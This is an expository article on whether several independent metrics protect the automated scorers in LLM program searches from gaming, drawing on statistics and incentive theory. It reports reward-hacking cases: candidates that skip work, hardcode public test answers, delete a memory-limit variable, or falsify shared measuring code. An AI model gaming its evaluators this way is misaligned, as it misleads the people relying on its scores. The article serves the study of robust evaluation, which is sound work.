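# Do Several Independent Metrics Make Automated Scorers Harder to Game?

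## How automated scorers combine several metrics

An automated scorer tests a computer program, a prompt or some other text and returns one or more numbers that represent its quality. Researchers pair such scorers with large language models (LLMs) to search for better programs. The model writes hundreds or thousands of *candidates*, the scorer grades each one, and the search keeps whichever score highest. No person has to read the candidates during the search, so its success depends on how accurately the scorer grades them.

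Automated scorers have gaps. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a timer doesn't check whether a program did its job. Some candidates score well only because of such a gap, for example by returning memorised answers or leaving out part of the work. An *exploit* is such a candidate or the trick behind it, and using one is *gaming* the scorer, which much of the literature calls reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge model's pass rate for written explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The new prompt had steered the system towards vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

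One proposed defence is to grade candidates on several unrelated *metrics*, each a number that stands in for one quality people want, such as correctness, speed, memory use or results on data the search has never seen. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of program searches from UC Berkeley, recommends this and advises adding tests that deliberately probe for cheating. But most searches rank candidates by a single number, so whoever combines the metrics has to decide how much correctness to trade for speed, and a bad decision gives the search something new to exploit. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that if a secondary metric carries too much weight, the search will improve that metric at the expense of the real goal.

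### The search loop

Cheng and colleagues divide the loop into five parts, which run in order:

1. A prompt generator assembles the problem statement, the relevant code and a few earlier candidates into a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new candidate, typically by editing existing code.
3. The scorer runs the candidate on a fixed set of workloads and returns its numbers.
4. A database stores the candidate together with its scores.
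5. A selector picks some of the stored candidates to go into the next prompt.

The loop repeats until the researchers are satisfied or the budget runs out. Cheng and colleagues capped each run in their main comparison at 100 rounds, and none of their ten tasks cost more than about $30. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that follows this pattern with thousands of samples from its models.

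The fifth step matters for gaming because high scorers become the parents of later candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection. The exploit then spreads through the population, making the rest of the search nearly worthless.

### Why keeping the best finds the scorer's flaws

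A candidate's score is s = q + e, where q is the quality people want and e is the scorer's error on that candidate. Picking the highest s favours candidates with a high e as well as those with a high q, so the winning score tends to overstate quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If 16 candidates are equally good and their errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will overstate quality by about 1.77 standard deviations on average, or 9 points. With only 4 candidates, the figure is about 1.03 standard deviations, or 5 points.

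Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version whenever it beat the current one on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the loop used the same 16 questions for every selection, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

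More test questions fix much of this problem, as long as the errors are random. But a program that exploits the scorer by returning memorised answers to the public tests will get the same perfect score however often the scorer repeats them. The chance of meeting an exploit depends on how rare exploits are and how many candidates the search tries. If each candidate independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding an exploit, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of meeting at least one, and a search of 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Real searches are probably worse once the first exploit appears, because its descendants inherit it. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) concludes from the same logic that a stronger evaluator choosing among fewer candidates can beat a weaker one choosing among many.

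A scorer's errors are dangerous only when they differ between candidates and the search can reach them. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every candidate's true quality, which makes its scores wrong but leaves the ranking correct.

Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people select for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

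- In *regressional* Goodhart the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the measure partly selects noise. The winner's curse belongs here.
- In *extremal* Goodhart the search leaves the range of ordinary candidates, and the correlation that held among ordinary candidates breaks down.
- In *causal* Goodhart the measure and the goal go together only because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers the case of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.
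- In *adversarial* Goodhart something actively manipulates the measure. The same paper judged the models of 2022 too weak for this, and warned that its results might not hold once models were capable of it.

The damage from selection depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are common enough (the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), a higher score goes with *lower* quality among the top scorers. Exploits look more like the second case, because most candidates contain none and the few that do can gain a great deal.

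### Five ways to combine metrics

Suppose a scorer computes several metrics, m₁ to mₖ, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. There are five common ways to combine them into a decision, and real scorers often mix these methods.

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before any other metric counts. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises users to make correctness a gate, so that a wrong program fails no matter how fast it runs, and calls this the primary defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests returning a score such as −10,000 when a candidate fails its validation tests. Under a strict gate, however, a near miss gets the same score as a hopeless program. Cheng and colleagues prefer to give invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because some of them contain ideas that later candidates can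 use. But if wrong programs can earn partial credit, so can programs that exploit the scorer.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each metric by a fixed weight and adds the results: w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ. If speed has a weight of 0.3 and held-out tests have a weight of 0.1, a gain of 0.1 in speed offsets a loss of 0.3 on the held-out tests. Google Cloud recommends this as the simplest place to start, provided the metrics have comparable ranges, because an unbounded metric will dominate one that cannot exceed 1. Even with comparable ranges, the weights are hard to choose. On a task that involved balancing work across processors, Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how much weight to give balance relative to the algorithm's running time.

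A *product* multiplies the metrics together. If any metric is zero, the total is zero, so high scores on the other metrics can't make up for total failure on one. They can make up for partial failure, since doubling one metric exactly offsets halving another. Google Cloud advises against multiplicative scores because those that divide by a metric such as latency can change sharply when that metric changes a little.

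The *minimum* takes a candidate's worst metric as its score, so a strong result on one metric cannot make up for a weak result on another. Improving any metric except the weakest does not raise the score, so a search can lack guidance on which changes help. The rule also depends heavily on how the metrics are scaled, since someone has to decide that 0.5 for speed is as bad as 0.5 for correctness.

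Using a *Pareto front* avoids combining the metrics into a single number. One candidate *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. The front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates, and a person settles the trade-offs among them at the end. This is a weak filter against gaming because a candidate with the outright best score on any metric can't be dominated, even if it gamed that metric. The filter also weakens as metrics are added. Google Cloud recommends three to five because, with more, almost every program is best at something.

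Scorers that use several metrics still tend to reduce them to a single ranking. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a scorer that returns separate scores and penalties alongside one combined value, which the search maximises.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who recommend several independent metrics can mean three things by the word, and the differences decide whether the defence works.

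Metrics may measure different qualities, such as speed and memory use. Yet a program that skips half its work will usually score better on both.

Metrics may have *unrelated errors*, so that whatever wrongly raises one score does not tend to raise another. For example, two sets of tests drawn from different data both measure correctness, but using both still protects against memorised answers, because memorising the answers to the first set does not help with the second.

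Metrics may also come from *separate data or code*. This helps against exploits that attack the scoring system itself, such as a program that tampers with the clock, but it doesn't guarantee unrelated errors. For example, two judge models with separate weights can both give longer answers higher scores.

Resistance to gaming depends on metrics having unrelated errors, so "independent" here means that their errors are unrelated. The other two properties are useful to the extent that they help make errors unrelated. An error that raises several metrics at once is a *shared error*. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that shared errors are the ones to worry about because averaging cancels mistakes specific to one judge but leaves mistakes common to all judges open to exploitation.

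### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a scorer rates four candidates on four metrics. The model that writes the candidates has access to the public tests. The held-out tests use data that has not been available to the model or the search. The weighted sum gives the public tests a weight of 0.4, speed 0.3, memory 0.2 and the held-out tests 0.1.

| Candidate | Public tests | Speed | Memory | Held-out tests | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
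|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the task honestly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| B: skips part of the work | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| C: hardcodes the public answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| D: deceives the measuring code all four metrics share | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cases like B have occurred in real searches. Cheng and colleagues asked for cheaper ways to send data between cloud providers and got a program that left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. When the task was to balance the work of a large model's specialised sub-networks ("experts") across processors, one solution achieved excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must receive at least one copy.

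With D set aside for now, the weighted sum ranks A, the honest program, behind both exploits. A comes first if the held-out weight rises above 0.28 and the other three shrink in proportion, but nobody choosing the weights in advance would know that threshold. The product eliminates C, which scores zero on the held-out tests, but still ranks B above A, by 0.27 to 0.225. The minimum picks A. The Pareto front keeps all three, because A leads on the held-out tests, B beats A on speed and memory, and C beats B on the public tests.

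Which candidate wins depends on what the gates check. Suppose a candidate must pass every public test, and speed ranks the survivors. B is eliminated because it scored only 0.9, and C beats A on speed. If a second gate requires at least 0.8 on the held-out tests, C fails and only A is left. This second gate is reliable only while the held-out data stay out of the search. If the search loop consulted them in every round, it would select candidates on the held-out tests too, and those scores would show the inflation that Hu and Tang found.

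D defeats all of these methods. It has the highest sum, product and minimum, and it dominates the other three. It is also the fastest to pass both gates, though it ties with C if only the public gate is used. All four metrics run through the same measuring code, so a program can game them all by falsifying what that code records. A candidate in one of the Berkeley searches did something similar on a smaller scale when it deleted the variable that held a memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without the limit.

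A scorer that used only the public tests would have tied A with C and D at 1.0 and ranked B below them. The held-out gate separates A from C, which is a clear improvement. However, the weighted sum rewards B's shortcut, because B loses 0.04 on the public tests and 0.06 on the held-out tests but gains 0.25 for speed and memory. This leaves two claims to test against the evidence. The first is that several checks block exploits that would succeed against a single metric. The second is that combining those checks creates new exploits, including some that the single metric would have penalised.

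## Statistical theory: how shared errors limit the gain from extra metrics

The case for adding checks is that a bad candidate's chances of passing each one multiply when the checks' errors are independent. Suppose a bad candidate has a 1% chance of passing each of three such checks. Its chance of passing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Among 10,000 bad candidates, a single check would let through about 100, while the three together would most likely let through none.

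Now suppose the three checks also share a flaw that one bad candidate in a thousand exploits. For example, they might all use the same measuring code, which a program can make report false results. The same 10,000 tries now yield about ten exploits that pass all three checks. Adding a fourth check with the same flaw makes lucky passes another hundred times rarer, but those ten exploits still pass.

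Such a flaw is hard to spot by looking at the checks one or two at a time. Each check still lets through only about 1.1% of bad candidates, barely more than before. The correlation between any two checks' errors is about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yet all the checks now fail together a thousand times more often. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab cite a proof by Josef Chen that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail together. A low correlation between metrics is therefore weak evidence that few exploits pass them all.

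### Nine judges that made the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of language models falls short of independence. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. Individual models got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair.

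All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

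The difficulty of some pairs, which would make any group of judges fail on them together, explained only a small part of the shortfall. When Kohli grouped the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, difficulty accounted for 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The average correlation between errors was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs of models each combined different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

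Across this task and three others, the more elaborate voting rules that behaved stably closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers to set each judge's weight.

These were classification and preference tasks with fixed items, and nothing was being optimized to fool the judges. Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for code review. A test suite and a timer may well share fewer errors than two language models do. But a search that rewards high scores will tend to find errors that all the judges share, so a fixed set of items could understate the effect of shared errors.

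### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey sampling explains why nine judges can be worth about two. Suppose J judges estimate the same quality, and each judge's score equals the true quality plus an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The 1/J term shrinks as the panel grows. The other term doesn't: it approaches ρ, so a large panel still has an error variance of about ρσ². Dividing σ² by the panel's variance gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

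J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For positive ρ, the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges provide 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The first five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, so the last four add only 0.22. Human annotators did better. An approximate version of the same calculation gives ten of them between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task.

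This formula describes the typical error of a panel, but a search selects an extreme score. Afrin and Shihab link the two. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, a condition statisticians call sub-Gaussian. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error and K the number of candidates. (For errors that are not normal, v has to be a larger number that also accounts for the tails.) If the panel has no constant bias, the expected amount by which it overrates the winning candidate is at most

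√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The reasoning takes two steps. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among all K candidates. And with thin tails, the chance that any one error exceeds a threshold falls so fast as the threshold rises that multiplying it by K moves the likely maximum only a little.

The table shows this calculation for judges with σ = 1. The last column gives the search budget at which each panel's bound reaches 3.72, the bound for a single judge with 1,000 candidates.

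| Panel | Variance v | Effective judges | Bound at 1,000 candidates | Candidates at which the bound reaches 3.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1 | 3.72 | 1,000 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.86 | about 10¹² |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.94 | about 63,000 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.9 | 0.925 | 1.08 | 3.57 | about 1,750 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.63 | 1,000,000 |

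For a search over 1,000 candidates, four independent judges halve the bound, and the search would need about a trillion candidates to bring it back to the single judge's level. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 63,000 candidates are enough. The required number of candidates is 1,000 raised to the power of the effective number of judges, which is 4 when they are independent and 1.6 at this correlation. Even with unlimited judges at the same correlation, a million candidates would be enough.

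These figures are upper bounds, not a measured scaling law. If the errors are normal and independent across candidates, the largest error approaches the bound as K grows. But the winner may not have the largest error, because high quality also helps a candidate win. The loss in true quality, compared with picking the best available candidate, has a bound twice as large.

The formula also assumes that every judge is estimating the same thing, as when several sets of tests check correctness or several models grade the same explanation. It does not apply to a score that adds speed to memory use, because a high value on one metric is not an error in measuring the other.

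### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges all give one program 8 points and another 6. All three may be right, or the first program may deserve only 5 and every judge may overrate it by 3 for the same reason. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

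When judges make similar errors, they agree more, but averaging their scores helps less, so low disagreement can accompany a less accurate average. For J judges with equal error variance σ², error correlation ρ and no individual biases, the expected spread of scores around the panel's average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With four judges and σ = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts this spread from 0.75 to 0.075 but raises the variance of the panel's average error from 0.25 to 0.925. A scorer that discards candidates on which its judges disagree would therefore keep exploits that all the judges overrate similarly.

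Detecting a shared error requires an *anchor*, a measurement of quality from outside the panel, such as an exact answer key. For a program search, the anchor might be held-out tests run on separate measuring code, or a person's review of the winning program.

An anchor has errors of its own, though. If an auditor compares every judge with one noisy anchor, the anchor's noise enters every comparison and looks like an error the judges share. Using two anchors with unrelated errors solves this, because the part of the apparent error that appears against both must come from the judges. Afrin and Shihab tested this on simulated data in which the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625. As they added noise to a single anchor, the estimate based on it rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

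Finding two such anchors in practice is harder. The same paper compared two reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) from different families, neither of which belonged to the panel. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The measured loss from using the panel depended heavily on which model served as the anchor (3.8 against 6.1 on the mathematics problems and 4.0 against 7.3 on the open-ended prompts), so two learned judges from different families are not a substitute for an answer key.

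### What adaptive search does to the guarantee

The bound applies most directly to a search that draws all its candidates from one fixed source and keeps the best. Program searches instead adapt to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to adaptive searches, but their extension requires that, given everything the search has seen so far, the panel's error on the next candidate still averages zero and large errors are no more likely than the bound assumes.

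A program search probably breaks this condition once it finds an exploit. In the example with three checks, a bad candidate starts with a 0.1% chance of exploiting the shared flaw. If half the descendants of the first candidate to exploit it inherit the trick, the chance rises to 50% among them. Measurements of the scorer's errors made before the search began would not reveal this increase. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeatedly training a model against its judges can cause a similar problem, by moving the model towards outputs that the judges assess badly. Anyone who relies on the bound would therefore need to keep comparing the metrics with an anchor on the candidates the search is currently producing.

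### Simulations and audits with real models

Afrin and Shihab first tested the bounds on simulated data. They tried 120 combinations of panel size (one to eight judges), correlation (0 to 0.9) and search budget (2 to 32 candidates), with 50,000 simulated prompts for each. True quality and errors both followed normal distributions. Averaged over prompts, the largest error among the candidates was at most 79% of its bound, the winner's overrating at most 56%, and the loss in quality at most 12%. The simulated errors met the theory's assumptions by design, so the simulations check the mathematics and the code but cannot show that real judges behave this way. The largest budget, 32 candidates, is also small compared with the thousands in a large program search.

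An audit with real models used five reward models from three families to judge answers that two small language models wrote to 200 test prompts. A reward model from a fourth family stood in for true quality. With 32 candidate answers per prompt, moving from one judge to a panel of four reduced the overrating of the winning answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardised scale. The loss in quality fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

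That figure could understate the panel's independence, because the single anchor's noise counts as shared error. The comparison also mixes the effect of adding judges with the effect of which judges were added, so Afrin and Shihab call the declines descriptive.

Their later audit is better designed. It covered all 31 panels that the five reward models can form, gave every panel the same candidates, and used the exact answers to GSM8K problems as the anchor. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and 120 of the problems served as the final test. On these, the full panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overrated its choices less.

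Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, although the 32 candidates included a correct one for about 37% of them. Five alternatives to the plain average, including taking the minimum and giving less weight to judges with similar errors, were correct on 7.5% to 10.8% of problems, and none differed reliably from the average. The answer-writing model was very weak and the audit used only one task, so it could have missed small differences between the rules. Still, the results fit the theory that extra judges reduce overrating but help much less with finding the right answer.

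Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the theory to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error from real data. They used 80 pairs of answers, each from a different problem set aside for the purpose. In all 855 combinations they tested, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. For most projects, the formulas are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for guaranteeing a limit on a particular scorer's error.

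### When rare errors are very large

All these bounds assume that errors have thin tails, which exploits can violate. Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates whose quality and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in a thousand also contains an exploit worth 10 extra points. The exploits raise the variance of the error only from 1 to about 1.1. With this variance, the formula gives a limit of 4.5 points on how much the scorer will overrate the winner on average. But about ten candidates contain the exploit, one of them almost certainly wins, and the scorer overrates it by about 11 points. The winner's true quality is about 1.1, compared with 2.7 if no exploits existed. Afrin and Shihab also warn that when errors are heavy-tailed, a bound calculated from the variance can be far too optimistic.

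In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang consider a goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a metric whose error has a power-law tail. Selecting on the metric helps at first but starts to hurt roughly when the fraction of candidates kept falls below √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between the metric and the goal across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, this happens at the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, keeping only the best of 1,000 candidates would require 0.9999995.

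The rule depends on the shape of both distributions. When the goal also had a power-law tail, the harm in their example began at around the top one in four million, much later than the simple rule's prediction of near the top one in 256. High correlations reported for a metric on ordinary candidates still provide little reassurance, because a search keeps only a tiny fraction of the candidates it tries.

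Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a score as quality plus an independent error and study the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average eventually returns to that of unselected candidates, because a very high score is then almost always the result of a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

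Here "independent" means that a metric's error is unrelated to the candidate's quality, not that it is unrelated to other metrics' errors, though both conditions matter. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre candidates have any error. Extreme selection then produces mediocre candidates, because the largest errors raise their scores above the accurate scores of excellent ones. Program searches may resemble this case, since an exploit can raise the score of a program that skips the work more than the score of one that does the work well.

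To test whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. These results are mildly encouraging for learned judges, although the researchers could not rule out higher scores elsewhere. They are weak evidence about timers and test suites, where one successful trick can make a program appear many times faster than it is.

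Light tails alone don't explain why earlier experiments found that heavy optimisation against reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines such dependence. When goal and error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes little. The goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, even though the metric gradually stops distinguishing among the top candidates.

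In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse candidates, and stronger selection drives the goal towards its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the decline faster here, because very high scores then come only from even worse candidates. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which candidates the large errors favour, as well as how thick the tail is.

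### Averages and heavy tails

Averaging several metrics reduces large errors much less when the errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. Suppose a single metric overrates a candidate by some large amount one time in a thousand. If the errors are normal, the average of four independent metrics overrates a candidate by that much about three times in ten billion. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, the average does so roughly one time in 16,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that an average has a tail as heavy as that of its heaviest-tailed component.

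They suggest using methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of extreme values. The median is a simple example. If an exploit adds 10 points to one of five metrics, the average rises by 2 and the median hardly moves. If the exploit adds 10 points to all five, both rise by 10.

Another option is to limit the range of each metric. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the extreme outcome they describe, but a limit can distort the goal when very large values are real. In their example, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. A limit also doesn't prevent an exploit from earning the maximum score on every metric.

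El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect that gaming several evaluators at once will be harder than gaming one, and they compare this to judging a student by several exams. They present this as a direction for future work and point out that the metrics might not be independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi also list combining metrics as a topic for further research. Neither paper proves that a combined score resists gaming.

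## Theory of incentives: unmeasured qualities, weights and successive tests

Even if every metric were perfectly accurate, two problems would remain. First, the metrics could miss important qualities. A timer doesn't measure whether a program leaks private data, for example. Second, anyone who adds a speed score to a memory score has to decide how much speed is worth how much memory. Economists have studied both problems for decades, because an employer who pays staff by results faces them too.

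*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who write contracts with people who design objectives for AI systems. Both have to translate their goals into something they can put into practice, which limits what they can ask for. Not everything in the economic models carries over, because a program search has no feelings about work or pay. Scarcity still applies, since running time, memory and the number of candidates are limited, and improving one quality can leave less of them for another.

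### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests cover.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost, C, which rises at an increasing rate with effort. The employer receives a benefit, B, with diminishing returns. The employer sees only signals of effort and pays a fixed wage plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of signal i. The worker raises effort on each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns.

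Now suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, but measures it without error. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the first task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the second task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks don't compete for effort, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should set the pay rate for the first task at B₁. If they compete, the rate should be lower, and it can fall to zero or below even though the measurement is perfect. If work on one task makes the other easier, the rate should be higher than B₁.

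In a more extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. If the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put no effort into the details. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus.

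This result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. In a program search, the rough counterpart is the qualities that a language model's code has by default, such as sensible error handling. Selecting hard for speed can remove these qualities, while lighter selection may preserve them.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems whose evaluators cover only some of the qualities that matter. It assumes the system gives each uncovered quality only a fraction of its true weight. Effort on those qualities then never exceeds the best level, and it is below that level whenever the best plan and the system's own plan both include some effort on them. The paper credits this general conclusion to Holmstrom and Milgrom.

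Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that need no new metric. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with an unmeasured task, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In a program search, this could mean letting the model edit a slow inner loop but not the surrounding security checks.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how much harm an incomplete objective can do. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources rule out having a lot of everything. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives an AI system an objective that includes only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system raises that objective as far as it can.

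Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

How much this matters depends on how much value is lost when a quality is neglected. Suppose a search divides 12 units of effort among three qualities, and the scorer measures each quality it covers as the square root of the effort put into it. The true value of the result is the sum of all three square roots, so the first unit of effort put into a quality adds more value than the tenth. The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms, which fall without limit as effort approaches zero.

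| Qualities scored | Effort on each | True value (square roots) | Loss | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Two | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 1.10 | no lower limit |
| One | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 2.54 | no lower limit |

With square roots, adding a second metric cuts the loss from 2.54 to 1.10, even though one quality still gets nothing. With logarithms, the loss is unbounded whether the scorer covers one quality or two, but the second metric still reduces it at any given stage of the search. When the search has cut each unscored quality to 0.01 units, the second metric lowers the loss from 10.9 to 5.2, and at 0.0001 units it lowers the loss from 20.1 to 9.8, a reduction of roughly half in both cases.

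The square roots might describe a quality such as tidy code, where total neglect is a nuisance. The logarithms fit security better, where neglect can do more harm than all the other improvements can make up for. A designer therefore learns little from the number of metrics without some idea of what happens to the unmeasured qualities.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, raising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes true value below any given level. A better search algorithm does not help, because the result holds for every algorithm that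 keeps raising the objective towards its maximum.

Real searches stop before that point, and stopping can make a big difference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but whose objective includes only two of these. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, ending below its starting level whichever two the designers choose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose reducing the risk from a badly specified objective by limiting how hard a system optimises.

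### Changing the metrics during the search

An incomplete set of metrics can work much better if people revise it during the search. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can reach the best outcome by repeatedly choosing a new objective, as long as the system leaves the attributes outside the current objective unchanged. Each new objective should include the attribute where extra resources would currently do the most good and the one where they would do the least.

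In the 12-unit example with square roots, suppose the current split is 9, 2 and 1, worth 5.41. The scorer covers the first and third qualities, which have the most and least effort, and holds the second fixed. The search moves to 5, 2 and 5, worth 5.89. The scorer then covers the second quality and one of the other two, which gives 3.5, 3.5 and 5 in some order, worth 5.98. Further rounds approach 4, 4 and 4, even though the scorer never covers more than two qualities at once.

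This works only if someone knows which quality the search is neglecting, so people must keep checking what the scorer leaves out. Holding unscored qualities constant is also hard when nobody has a complete list of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system may damage those qualities without limit for a tiny gain in its objective, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

They also analyse a less strict case, in which the system may lower an unscored attribute only to free resources for a scored one. The person should then score the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Small gains in the objective are guaranteed to be real gains near the starting point, but the person has to revise the objective before the system moves too far.

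### Weights set an exchange rate

Even if a scorer covers every quality, the search still has only one number to raise if the metrics are combined in a weighted sum. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, treats any procedure that ends in a ranking as a single proxy, however many measurements or expert judgements it uses.

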